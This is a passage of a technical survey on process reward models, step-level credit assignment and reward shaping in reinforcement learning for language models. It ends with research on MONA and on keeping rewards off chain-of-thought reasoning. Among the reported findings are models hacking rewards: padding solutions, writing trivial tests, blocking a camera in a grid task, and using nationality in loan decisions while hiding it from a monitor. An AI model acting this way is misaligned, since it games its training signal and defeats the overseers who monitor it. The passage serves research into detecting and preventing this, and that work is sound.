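A policy gradient multiplies each step's ∇ log π by a weight. In the theory of shaping, this weight is the sum of the step's reward and all later ones. An algorithm can instead use only the step's reward. The table shows both weights for the failed solution above, along with the single weight that an outcome reward gives every step.

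| Weight | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome minus starting value | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Changes added from this step on | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| This step's change alone | +0.1 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.2 |

GRPO uses the weights in the first row, apart from scaling. In the second row, each weight is the outcome minus the value just before the step. That value doesn't depend on which step the model writes next, so it is a baseline, like the predictions of PPO's critic, and subtracting it leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

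Only the third row credits step 1 for being a good step in a failed solution. If the values are those of the current model, the third row is the average of the second over all the ways the model might continue. All three rows then have the same expected gradient, but the third removes the randomness of the later steps.

*VinePPO* (2024) estimates these values by sampling continuations from the current model at intermediate points, instead of using PPO's critic. The critic predicted values poorly, and VinePPO consistently beat both PPO and methods that don't assign credit to individual steps on several sets of mathematics problems. Its estimates are noisy but unbiased, so it changes how quickly the model learns but not the objective it optimizes.

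When the values come from a different model, adding later rewards can lead to a different policy than using one step's reward alone. Suppose a solution can begin with algebra or geometry, and two models each choose algebra half the time.

| Chance of a right answer | After algebra | After geometry | Before choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Other model | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

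Under the other model's values, geometry gets a first reward of +0.1 and algebra −0.1. If the algorithm uses only this reward, it trains the current model towards geometry, which the model is bad at. Adding the later rewards corrects this. The current model usually fails after choosing geometry, so the later rewards average −0.7 after geometry and only −0.1 after algebra. The totals are −0.6 for geometry and −0.2 for algebra, and this 0.4 gap in favour of algebra equals the gap between the current model's own success rates.

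### Progress as another model would see it

Training towards geometry can still be useful, because the current model may fail there only for lack of practice. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, build on this idea. They call the other model the prover and weight each step by

(value of the step for the current model) + α × (change in the prover's chance of success)

In the example, subtracting the current model's average leaves 0.2 − 0.1α for algebra and −0.2 + 0.1α for geometry. The outcome term determines the sign of both values when α is below 2, and the prover term determines it when α is above 2.

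Using the current model as its own prover only multiplies the ordinary gradient by 1 + α, so it achieves nothing. Very strong and very weak provers are also uninformative. A very strong prover succeeds from almost any point, even after a step that just restates the question, and a very weak one fails from almost any point, so a single step barely changes either one's chance of success. Setlur and colleagues therefore look for provers that can distinguish between the current model's steps and whose ratings of those steps still correlate with that model's own chances of success.

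One choice of prover is the current model with best-of-K sampling. If the model succeeds 10% of the time after a good step and 2% after a bad one, the gap is 8 percentage points with one attempt and 54 with 16. With 256 attempts, the gap is less than 1 point because the prover nearly always succeeds after either step. A moderate K therefore gives the clearest signal. A prover can be weaker than the model it trains, provided that its successes and failures help distinguish good steps from bad ones.

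Setlur and colleagues trained networks to predict a prover's progress and used them with Gemma 2 models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Compared with reinforcement learning on outcome rewards, training was 5 to 6 times as sample-efficient and ended with over 6% higher accuracy. The trained model also solved some hard problems that the starting model couldn't solve with a very large number of samples. They report that earlier process rewards with automatic labels had improved on outcome rewards by only 1 to 2%. But training the predictor requires sampling the prover's continuations, so using fewer training samples may not reduce total computation.

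### Why adding raw scores rewards padding

Most PRMs score the quality of each step, and these scores don't cancel when summed, as changes in value do. Twelve steps at 0.8 add up to 9.6, while four steps at 0.9 add up to 3.6. If each score is the chance that a step is correct given the earlier ones, the short solution has a 66% chance of being correct and the long one 7%, yet the long one gets more than twice the reward. If most scores are negative, the sum rewards stopping early instead.

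Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame this kind of sum for much of the reward hacking seen with PRMs. Their method, PURE, bases a solution's reward on its lowest-scoring step. That step and every step before it receive the lowest score as their credit, and later steps receive zero. The table uses made-up scores for a solution whose third step is wrong.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 (wrong) | Step 4 |
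|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM score | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.5 |
| Scores added from this step on | 1.6 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| Credit from the minimum | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |

The sum barely penalises the wrong step and strongly rewards the opening. In a real example from Cheng and colleagues, the opening steps were the model's preliminary thinking and the later steps were its attempted solution. Training on sums made the thinking more likely and the attempt less likely, so the model learned to think without solving the problem.

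PURE needs only a small change to existing code. It multiplies each score rᵢ by exp(−rᵢ/T)/Σexp(−rⱼ/T), where T is a temperature, and adds the results as usual. As T approaches zero, only the lowest score keeps any weight.

A PRM that selects answers well can still ruin training if the algorithm combines its scores badly. Cheng and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models using a PRM that had learned from PRM800K's human labels. When this PRM chose among 1,024 answers to each MATH problem, accuracy was 62.6%, compared with 57.4% for majority voting. But training collapsed almost at once when the algorithm summed the PRM's step scores. When it used the minimum score instead, the models reached about the same accuracy as with a verifier, in around 30% of the training steps.

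The minimum is still not potential-based, so it changes the objective to writing solutions whose worst step gets a high PRM score. Adding steps can lower the minimum but never raise it, which may encourage very short solutions. Cheng and colleagues saw models produce a single step or none, and they changed the baseline to prevent the single-step case. Adding a small share of verifier rewards (10%) reduced the hacking further and produced their best model based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which averaged 53.3% on five benchmarks. But training could still collapse within five gradient steps when the verifier accepted long, repetitive answers as correct.

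Rewards for progress can encourage padding too, if they count gains and ignore losses. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures progress by the log-probability the model assigns to the known correct answer. Suppose this goes from −3 to −2, back to −2.5, and then to −1.5. Counting every rise gives a total of 2, although the net gain is only 1.5, so a model could increase its reward by repeatedly lowering and raising the log-probability. The paper's method, SWAP, counts only gains above the previous best, which gives 1 + 0 + 0.5 = 1.5.

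SWAP also penalises correct solutions that are longer than the median correct one for the same prompt, and puts most of the penalty on the steps that contribute least. It applies step rewards only when the final answer is right. SWAP raised a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 47.7% to 53.4% and cut its average length from 9,775 to 3,486 tokens. On a 7-billion-parameter model, SWAP scored 66.8% with 4,072 tokens. Laser-D, an existing method for shortening answers, scored 66.7% with 4,573, so most of the benefit on the larger model may be achievable without step-level rewards.

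### Combining a PRM with a verifier

A developer who has a verifier can use it to limit the damage from a faulty PRM. PRIME does this by retraining an implicit PRM on the verifier's results throughout training. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME samples a group of answers from the policy in each round, checks them, and trains the PRM to predict which are right. Each token's advantage then combines the PRM's scores for that token and later ones with the outcome reward. Both parts use the other answers in the group as a baseline.

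An implicit PRM's scores add up to its predicted reward for the whole answer, so padding an answer doesn't raise the total unless the PRM wrongly predicts higher rewards for longer answers. The PRM's errors partway through a solution cancel out in the sum, as they do with shaping, but the policy can exploit errors in the total until the next update corrects the PRM. Step labels may add little. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which proposed implicit PRMs, found that Math-Shepherd's step labels brought no further improvement.

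VeriGate (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses a PRM only when the verifier rejects every answer in a group. Such groups give GRPO no training signal. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct got every answer in the group wrong for 45.6% of MATH prompts, and after an epoch of GRPO it still did so for 39.9%. For these prompts, VeriGate adds up the PRM's scores from each step onwards and standardises the sums across the group. For all other prompts, it is the same as GRPO.

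The table shows accuracy in per cent for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Dr. GRPO is a version of GRPO that corrects a bias in its updates and uses no PRM.

| Training | AMC | MATH-500 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 15.1 | 39.8 | 24.8 |
| Dr. GRPO | 15.7 | 44.4 | 26.6 |
| Product of step scores as the reward | 3.6 | 14.2 | 10.0 |
| Product of step scores, only when all answers fail | 25.3 | 39.6 | 26.7 |
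| VeriGate without the gate | 7.2 | 34.0 | 21.7 |
| VeriGate | 27.7 | 41.6 | 27.8 |

Restricting the PRM to failed groups mattered far more than how the algorithm combined the PRM's scores. Agrawal and colleagues report average improvements over GRPO of about 20% for this model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Those figures average the relative gains on each test, so tests with low scores count heavily. In percentage points, the average gains are 3.0 and 1.6.

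VeriGate still uses sums, so it can still favour padding. If a group contained only the twelve-step and four-step solutions from the earlier example, every step of the short solution would have a below-average sum and get a negative advantage. Standardising doesn't correct this, because it removes only a shift or rescaling shared by all the scores in a group. The gate also uses the PRM for the hardest prompts, and Agrawal and colleagues found that its scores matched correctness least well on hard datasets.

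Another experiment tested for reward hacking on very hard prompts. Training on the product of step scores raised the average score from the training PRM to 0.51, compared with 0.20 for VeriGate. A second PRM, not used in training, scored VeriGate's answers higher, at 0.14 compared with 0.03. Both models got fewer than 2% of the final answers right, so the test shows that VeriGate exploited the training PRM less, not that it learned to solve these problems.

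A more cautious method uses the PRM only to locate the first error. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, examined 3,000 wrong solutions and found that 88% began with at least one correct step. On average, 34% of the steps came before the first error. Their method, VPPO, gives correct solutions a reward of 1 and gives a smaller reward, α, to the steps before the first error in a wrong solution. It then subtracts the group's average reward. For stronger models, it also raises any negative advantage on these correct early steps to zero, so that training never discourages them.

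Liu and colleagues report that VPPO beat outcome rewards and earlier PRM methods, with one attempt per problem and with many. They also found eight AIME 2025 problems that a model failed 32 times in a row but solved at least once when it continued from one of its own correct openings. The model had 32 attempts from each opening, up to about 1,000 in total, so some of these successes may come from the extra attempts. VPPO's reward isn't potential-based, because a failed solution keeps its α. A correct but pointless opening gets as much reward as a useful one, although a right answer still gets the most.

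### Whether outcomes are harder to learn from

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that learning from outcome rewards needs at most a polynomial factor more data than learning from step rewards as the number of steps grows, if the training data cover the steps that a good policy would take. For 20 steps, a polynomial factor might be 20 or 400, while an exponential one could be 2²⁰, or about a million. The difference is therefore smaller than it seems, given that an outcome reward appears to provide much less information than a reward for every step. They conclude that any large gap between the two in practice probably comes from the algorithms.

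They also prove that, given a verifier or the ability to sample continuations, any policy's advantages can serve as an optimal process reward. This is plausible because, for any policy, the intermediate terms cancel as in the shaping formula, so the advantages add up to the outcome minus a constant.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) estimates the gap for a related problem, training a verifier to judge chains of n steps. Outcome labels require about n/ln n times as many examples as step labels, because the learner has to locate each error. That is 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times for 100. The estimate is consistent with Jia and colleagues' polynomial limit.

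VPPO's theorem shows a large advantage for step rewards, but it is compatible with that limit because it concerns a policy that almost never finds a right answer, so the policy's data don't cover the good paths. Liu and colleagues consider a tree of H steps in which very few paths lead to a right answer. Learning from outcomes takes at least about 2^H/H samples, while learning with their reward takes at most about H, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 20 steps, that is roughly 52,000 samples against 20. Step rewards thus have their largest advantage on problems that the model almost never solves, if the rewards are accurate there. Where the model already solves a fair share of its problems, theory gives less reason to expect a large gain.

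### What better credit costs

Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, compared step rewards with ordinary GRPO on equal computing budgets. They did 1,668 training runs on six models with up to 4 billion parameters, and fixed their main hypotheses and comparisons in advance. In the main experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on harder MATH problems. They cut each answer at five points, sampled continuations from each cut, and added the change in estimated value to the credit for each segment.

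With four continuations per cut, each answer needs 20 continuations. If these average half the length of a full answer, they use as many tokens as ten more answers. In the experiment, they made up 91% of all generated tokens. The same number of tokens was therefore enough for 584 updates with GRPO but only 50 with the step reward.

The table shows the step reward's accuracy minus GRPO's, in percentage points, over twelve runs of each method.

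| Continuations per cut | Equal updates | Equal tokens | Equal GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1.5 | −14.9 | −7.8 |
| 2 | | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| 1 | | −6.8 | −2.2 |

In an earlier set of five runs with four continuations, the step reward scored 14.3 points lower than GRPO at equal tokens. The gap is smaller at equal GPU time because generating many continuations in parallel takes less time per token than training on answers does. Each update with the step reward was slightly better, but GRPO could make many more updates.

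Singh and colleagues then allowed answers of up to 768 tokens and gave four versions of the step reward as much GPU time as GRPO needed for its whole token budget. None did better than GRPO. The version with four continuations trailed by 3.3 points. The version with one trailed by 1.1, which could be chance. A version modelled on VinePPO also trailed by 1.1. A version that also trained on the continuations, to avoid wasting them, trailed by 5.2.

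A small learned critic predicts each prefix's value from the model's hidden states, so it doesn't need the continuations. At equal tokens, one form of the critic scored slightly above GRPO and the other slightly below, both within a point. Fitting the critic took extra time, so at equal GPU time both forms scored below GRPO, by 0.7 and 1.2 points.

A reward can also point in the right direction and still harm training. Singh and colleagues isolated the part of the step reward's update that GRPO can't reproduce by reweighting whole answers, and compared it with an independent estimate of the best direction. The two agreed closely, with an average cosine of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement. In a separate experiment with equal numbers of updates, giving the step reward a small weight made no clear difference. A large weight lowered the score by 12.4 points, even though the agreement stayed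 high throughout. It also moved the model about 30 times as far from its starting point in KL divergence as the small weight did, which suggests over-optimisation.

These results apply to small models writing short answers. VinePPO used nine continuations at every step and models already fine-tuned on the task. By Singh and colleagues' account, it reached PPO's best accuracy in as little as a third of the time and outperformed GRPO. Their version kept VinePPO's way of assigning credit but not the rest of its method, so their results don't show that VinePPO's reported gains were wrong. But the time savings were relative to PPO, which also has to train a critic.

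Choosing better prompts was a more efficient use of compute. Training on prompts that the model was likely to solve about half the time raised accuracy by 1.7 points on one model and 0.8 on another when the number of tokens was equal. At equal GPU time, the gains were 1.0 and 0.5 points. Even these gains were modest, since plain GRPO with twice the initial learning rate came within half a point of them.

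### Process rewards for agents

An agent acts through tools, often over dozens of turns, and one outcome reward has to cover all of them. Scoring each turn by sampling continuations would require copying the agent's whole working environment at that turn. Developers can instead have a language model judge each turn, or check parts of the work with rules.

Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, trained a 30-billion-parameter coding model to repair programs that wouldn't compile. A repair earned 0.5 for compiling and another 0.5 if a judge model found it equivalent to a reference repair. They continued training from the same checkpoint with and without step scores from the judge.

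The scores only divided the outcome's credit among the steps and didn't add to the reward. Suppose that three equally long steps score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. If the repair did better than its group's average, the steps' weights are 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5, so the highest-scoring step gains the most probability. If it did worse, the weights are 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, so the lowest-scoring step loses the most. The weights average 1 in both cases, so extra steps can't earn extra reward. If all repairs in a group earn the same reward, the step scores have no effect.

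Training with step scores raised the share of correct repairs from 0.480 to 0.530 and cut the average number of steps from 23.50 to 17.02. The test set had 400 tasks, so the gain is 20 repairs. With one run of each kind, some of that gain could be chance. The drop in steps makes it unlikely that the improvement came from longer exploration.

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, added the judge's scores to the training signal itself. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers, using

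advantage of a turn = outcome advantage + λ × standardised judge score for that turn

with λ = 0.5. In one version λ stayed fixed, and in another it fell to zero between updates 20 and 30 of 50. A run counts as cut off if the agent used up its budget before finishing. "Fine Cut", the longest of the four types of task, involves adding sound and transitions.

| Training | Runs cut off | Turns per run | Overall score | Fine Cut score |
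|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 41.7 | 0.284 | 0.152 |
| Outcome only | 0.3% | 45.1 | 0.413 | 0.201 |
| Fixed process weight | 44.1% | 82.4 | 0.334 | 0.239 |
| Process weight reduced to zero | 6.2% | 56.9 | 0.447 | 0.293 |

When the process reward had a fixed weight, the agent inspected more footage and reasoned at greater length, which the judge rewarded, but it often never delivered a finished edit. After update 30, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. Reducing the weight to zero, so that only the outcome reward counted in the last 20 updates, fixed most of the problem, and the model kept much of what it had learned earlier. However, more runs were still cut off than with outcome rewards alone.

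Nearly all the benefit was on Fine Cut. On the other three task types, outcome-only training did about as well as the version with a falling weight. Zhao and colleagues suggest that long runs mix good and bad turns, which a single outcome reward can't separate. In the untrained model's Fine Cut runs, the judge rated 17% of turns good and 36% bad, whereas in the other tasks good turns far outnumbered bad ones.

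They also cite a proof by Sullivan and Koller (2025) that outcome-only GRPO contains an implicit process reward. Suppose four of eight answers share one opening and three of them are right, while the other four share a different opening and one is right. The average reward is 0.5, so the first opening gets an average advantage of +0.25 and the second −0.25. GRPO has in effect estimated the value of each opening. It can do this only where answers share an opening, which probably happens less in runs of 60 turns or more.

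Rule-based checks are an alternative to judges. Xu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning*, check, for example, whether a quotation appears in its source or a calculation is correct. The check scores for a run add up to at most 1. If all checks count equally, passing 9 of 12 gives the same score as passing 3 of 4, so extra steps don't raise the score by themselves, though steps with easy checks that always pass might. With Qwen3.5-4B, the method reached 60.18% accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, compared with 57.73% for GRPO.

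In the code-repair experiment, the judge's scores could only redistribute credit that the outcome had already assigned, while in the video-editing experiment they could reward turns in failed runs. The two experiments also differ in task, model and judge, so they can't show which use of step scores is better in general.

### DeepSeek's approach to process rewards

DeepSeek used a PRM with GRPO in its DeepSeekMath experiments in 2024. A year later, it listed PRMs among the unsuccessful attempts in its report on DeepSeek-R1 and gave three reasons. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, a learned PRM leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computation and complicates the pipeline. DeepSeek still considered PRMs useful for ranking answers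 and guiding search, but thought their benefits in large-scale reinforcement learning were too small to justify the extra computation.

The later experiments on reward hacking and cost support much of this. But PURE's results show that hacking depends partly on how the algorithm combines the scores, so using a PRM doesn't make it inevitable.

DeepSeek returned to judging reasoning in late 2025 with DeepSeekMath-V2, a model for writing mathematical proofs. A proof has no final answer to compare with a known result, so the verifier used for R1 doesn't apply. DeepSeek instead trained a language model as the verifier, which reads a complete proof, describes any problems and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. A second check tests whether those problems are real, which discourages the verifier from inventing faults. The proof-writing model earns reward for its proof's score and for assessing its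 own proof accurately. As the proofs improved, DeepSeek used repeated verification to label difficult new ones and retrained the verifier on them.

This verifier examines the reasoning but gives one score to the whole proof. DeepSeek therefore didn't have to divide proofs into steps, and a longer proof can't get a higher reward by accumulating more step scores. The verifier is still a learned model that the proof-writing model could exploit, so it has to keep improving as the proof-writing model improves.

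## Step supervision and the soundness of the reasoning

Most of the experiments so far judged a method by how many right answers it produced, but some researchers want process rewards in order to make a model's reasoning sound and its plans understandable. With an outcome reward, a model gets credit for any route to the right result, including a lucky guess or a trick, whereas a process reward depends on whether a judge endorses the steps. If process rewards do make reasoning sound and plans understandable, they may be worth having even where accuracy stays the same.

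### Right answers and right reasoning in school mathematics

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task. It used a 70-billion-parameter model and the school math problems of GSM8K, and measured two error rates. Final-answer error is the share of problems the model answers incorrectly. Reasoning error is the share of correct answers whose reasoning contains at least one faulty step. Human raters judged the reasoning on 200 problems per model.

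Their most process-based training was supervised fine-tuning on human-written solutions. The most outcome-based was the STaR loop. Starting from a prompt with five worked examples, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem and learned from those with the right final answer. (The paper calls this reinforcement learning, but the update is rejection-sampling fine-tuning.)

In other versions of the loop, a reward model chose the solutions. The outcome reward model learned to predict, at every step, whether the solution would end in the right answer. The PRM learned from human annotations that marked the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions. When the PRM guided training, the model built each solution one step at a time, keeping the best of 96 candidates at each step.

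Each model generated 96 solutions per test problem, and the answer came from either a majority vote or a vote weighted by a reward model. Errors are percentages.

| Training | Choice of answer | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with right answers | majority | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Human solutions | majority | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Human solutions, then own right answers | majority | 20.2 | 12.1 |
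| Own solutions with right answers | outcome model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Own solutions chosen by outcome model | outcome model | 13.8 | 5.5 |
| Human solutions | outcome model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Human solutions | PRM | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Human solutions, then outcome model | outcome model | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Human solutions, then PRM | PRM | 12.9 | 3.8 |

Under majority voting, training on correct final answers alone almost matched training on human solutions in final-answer error, and it needed only a few tokens of labels per problem instead of hundreds. But the model trained on answers alone used faulty steps to reach correct answers far more often. The size of that gap is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. The model's 19.8% reasoning-error rate would be 7.9% if a fault counted only when both raters saw it, and 31.7% if one rater were enough. The differences among the models with reasoning-error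 rates below 6% are too small to mean much.

Surprisingly, the outcome reward model's predictions agreed more often with the human step labels (85%) than with the outcome labels it was trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that a network can recognise a correct step more easily than it can work out the answer. Using this model instead of the answer key to choose training solutions cut reasoning error from 12.4% to 5.5% without any human step labels. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. In other fields, bad behaviour can raise the measured outcome, as when manipulating users raises their reported satisfaction.

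Some of the "reasoning errors" are also errors of expression. In the paper's example, a model correctly multiplies three outings by two face masks, writes that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day", and reaches the right total of 12 for two days. The sentence is wrong as written, but it is weak evidence that the model reached its answer through unsound reasoning.

Sound steps may also make a system's wrong answers easier to detect. When the model trained on human solutions declined to answer the 30% of problems on which the PRM was least confident, its final-answer error fell from 14.1% to 2.7%. With an outcome model selecting the problems to decline, error fell about fivefold for the model trained on human solutions and threefold for the one trained on right answers.

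### How often newer models are right for bad reasons

Reasoning models now solve much harder problems, on which a right answer is weaker evidence of sound reasoning. In *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), mathematics graduate students checked solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models from early 2025 trained with outcome rewards.

| Source of problems | Problems | Right answers | Right answers with sound reasoning |
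|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese olympiad, preliminary round | 59 | 88.1% | 53.8% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 31 | 41.9% | 0% |
| OpenMathReasoning, a training dataset | 56 | 92.9% | 57.7% |
| All | 146 | 80.1% | 49.6% |

The last column is calculated as a share of the right answers. ProcessBench's annotators found a similar share on Omni-MATH, but on GSM8K nearly all right answers had sound reasoning. A right answer is therefore good evidence of sound reasoning on easy problems but poor evidence on olympiad problems.

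The standard in this study is strict. A solution fails if it relies on a pattern seen in a few cases without proving that it holds, so the count of failed solutions includes incomplete arguments as well as false ones. The audit prompt in *Beyond Correctness* (2025) similarly lists guessing and skipped steps as flaws. If every step must be valid, a solution that contains a mistake and later corrects it also fails. *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) treats such corrections as a skill, and trains models to recover from errors that the researchers insert into their reasoning.

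Guo and colleagues attribute the flaws to outcome rewards, but they didn't test a comparable model trained differently. They also write that 57.7% of the sampled OpenMathReasoning solutions contain flaws. Their table gives the same figure for right answers with *sound* reasoning, so the share with flaws is probably closer to 42%.

Automated judges miss many of these flaws. Gemini 2.0 Flash had an F1 score of 75.9% at identifying unsound solutions when it judged each solution as a whole, and 83.4% when it checked each step separately. If about 60% of solutions are unsound, as they are for these 146 problems, a judge that rejects every solution has an F1 score of 75%.

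The gap between answers and reasoning may be narrowing. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which the gap widened as models grew, but in its own tests the gap shrank for the best and largest models, which relied less on superficial patterns. The figures for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B may therefore overstate the problem in current models.

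### The case for supervising process

Stuhlmüller and Byun set out the alignment argument for step supervision in April 2022 in Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. Ought was then building Elicit, an AI research assistant.

They start from tasks without usable outcomes. Nobody can wait decades to score a long-range forecast, so a developer who wants a model's help with one has to judge the reasoning. People already trust some results on this basis. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and its deployment plan. This is a good reason to supervise steps when outcomes are unavailable. Mathematics problems with an answer key do have usable outcomes, so the experiments above are barely relevant to this argument.

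Stuhlmüller and Byun argue that even when developers can measure outcomes, the measure is only a proxy for what they want. They say a capable enough system will eventually raise it by compromising sensors or corrupting institutions, if that is easier than doing the job. Uesato and colleagues give the milder example of an assistant that nudges its users towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. If users rate each action by itself, a later change in their preferences doesn't increase that action's reward, so training doesn't encourage the assistant to cause it.

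The argument also requires people to divide long tasks into short steps that they can judge on their merits. Ought calls this the fundamental problem, and it is probably the argument's weakest point. Uesato and colleagues note that developers can optimise a computer chip's layout for power consumption and area, but that judging each decision in the layout takes detailed expert knowledge. A model that knows more than its judges will also take good steps that they reject.

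Even when the steps are well chosen, the judge's score is only a proxy for the soundness of the reasoning. Reward hacking of PRMs shows that a model can learn to write steps that merely look plausible. Step supervision therefore shifts any gaming from the outcome measure to the judge. This helps if a single step is easier to check than a long plan, which is likely for a line of algebra but much less likely for a forecaster's claim that one precedent matters more than another.

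The written steps may also differ from the computation that produced the answer. Uesato and colleagues point out that most of a model's reasoning may happen inside the network, and urge particular caution where deception is possible. The Decoder reports cases in which models reasoned correctly about the appropriate action but then chose a different one in the response. Rewarding sound steps trains a model to write them, which is valuable to readers but guarantees little about how the model arrives at its decisions.

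Researchers also disagree about whether step supervision makes models less capable. Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that end-to-end training almost always does better on any single metric, and that it displaced more structured systems in vision and language. Lightman and colleagues claim the opposite for their PRM. They say process supervision has a negative "alignment tax" (a loss of performance from using a safer method) because it was both safer and better at picking right answers.

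That claim goes further than the experiment, which used the PRM only to choose among finished solutions, not to train a policy. In reinforcement learning, step rewards sped up training in PURE's experiments but weren't worth the added overhead in DeepSeek's or in Singh and colleagues'. Lightman and colleagues leave open whether the benefit extends beyond mathematics.

### MONA: approval in place of outcomes

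Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turn the idea into a training rule for agents. The name stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action on its own reward plus all the rewards that follow. MONA trains it only on

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate in foresight, without seeing what the action leads to. The model can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look useful to the overseer. It has no incentive to prepare a later reward by means that the overseer doesn't understand.

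MONA also excludes approval based on sampled continuations, such as Math-Shepherd's step scores, which Farquhar and colleagues rule out because they depend on outcomes. This dependence matters because, according to the theory of reward shaping, step rewards that preserve the optimal policy do so even when that policy exploits flaws in the outcome measure.

Researchers tested MONA in three artificial settings, using the same rewards for it and for ordinary reinforcement learning. In one, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A language model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for whether they covered the whole problem. If simple and thorough tests both score 0.9, but the program passes all the simple tests and only 60% of the thorough ones, ordinary reinforcement learning favours simple tests because their total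 reward is 1.9 rather than 1.5. MONA rewards the test-writing step only for the tests' own score, which is 0.9 in both cases, so it does not push the model towards simpler tests.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model wrote trivial tests and earned a high reward, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote better programs. The researchers had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, which makes the setting less realistic.

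In another setting, the model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, although the monitor detected almost nothing. Its performance dropped sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications. The MONA model scored about as high as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality made little difference to its performance.

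The last setting was a small grid on which an agent had to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a block going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead obstructed the camera with one block and then scored by pushing both into the hole, while the MONA agent didn't. Agents obstructed the camera more often with longer planning horizons, but when the approval was noisy, they needed a longer horizon to do the task well.

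MONA's protection depends on the approval not being based on outcomes. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers let a frozen model finish each task and used its result as the approval for the rewriting step. The trained model again learned to pass on nationality. Most automatic labels for PRMs come from a similar procedure, so a PRM trained on them would not give MONA's protection, even if the algorithm trained each step only on that step's score.

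MONA doesn't prevent tricks that take only one step, such as flattering the user or hard-coding the expected test results in a program. If simple tests had been slightly more likely to score as correct, MONA would have favoured them too. It also loses good strategies whose value the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", a winning move in the board game Go that top players first took for a blunder. They propose MONA for future systems whose plans people may be unable to evaluate, and don't recommend it for today's systems because the harm these can do is still limited.

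### Keeping rewards off the reasoning

Developers also use a model's written reasoning to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves it out. Training that rewards or penalises the written reasoning can make it a less reliable record of how the model reached its answer, so some developers ignore the reasoning when they compute the reward.

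OpenAI adopted this policy in guidelines for reinforcement learning published in September 2026. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* asks developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run. One guideline, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. Graders can still score the model's answer and actions.

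OpenAI has not always followed this guideline. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes how graders saw the reasoning during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis that this had not damaged monitorability. Accidental grading therefore doesn't always do noticeable harm, and the guideline is best seen as a precaution.

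Hiding the reasoning from graders doesn't remove all pressure on it either, because a policy gradient reinforces every token the model wrote on the way to a rewarded answer, including the reasoning. In one run of the loan experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so the model earned reward for mentioning nationality. The model still used nationality without mentioning it. The researchers think it was disinclined to mention nationality even before training. The experiment is therefore evidence that rewards for outcomes can produce hidden reasoning, but not that the monitor's penalty caused it.

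### Where the two policies conflict

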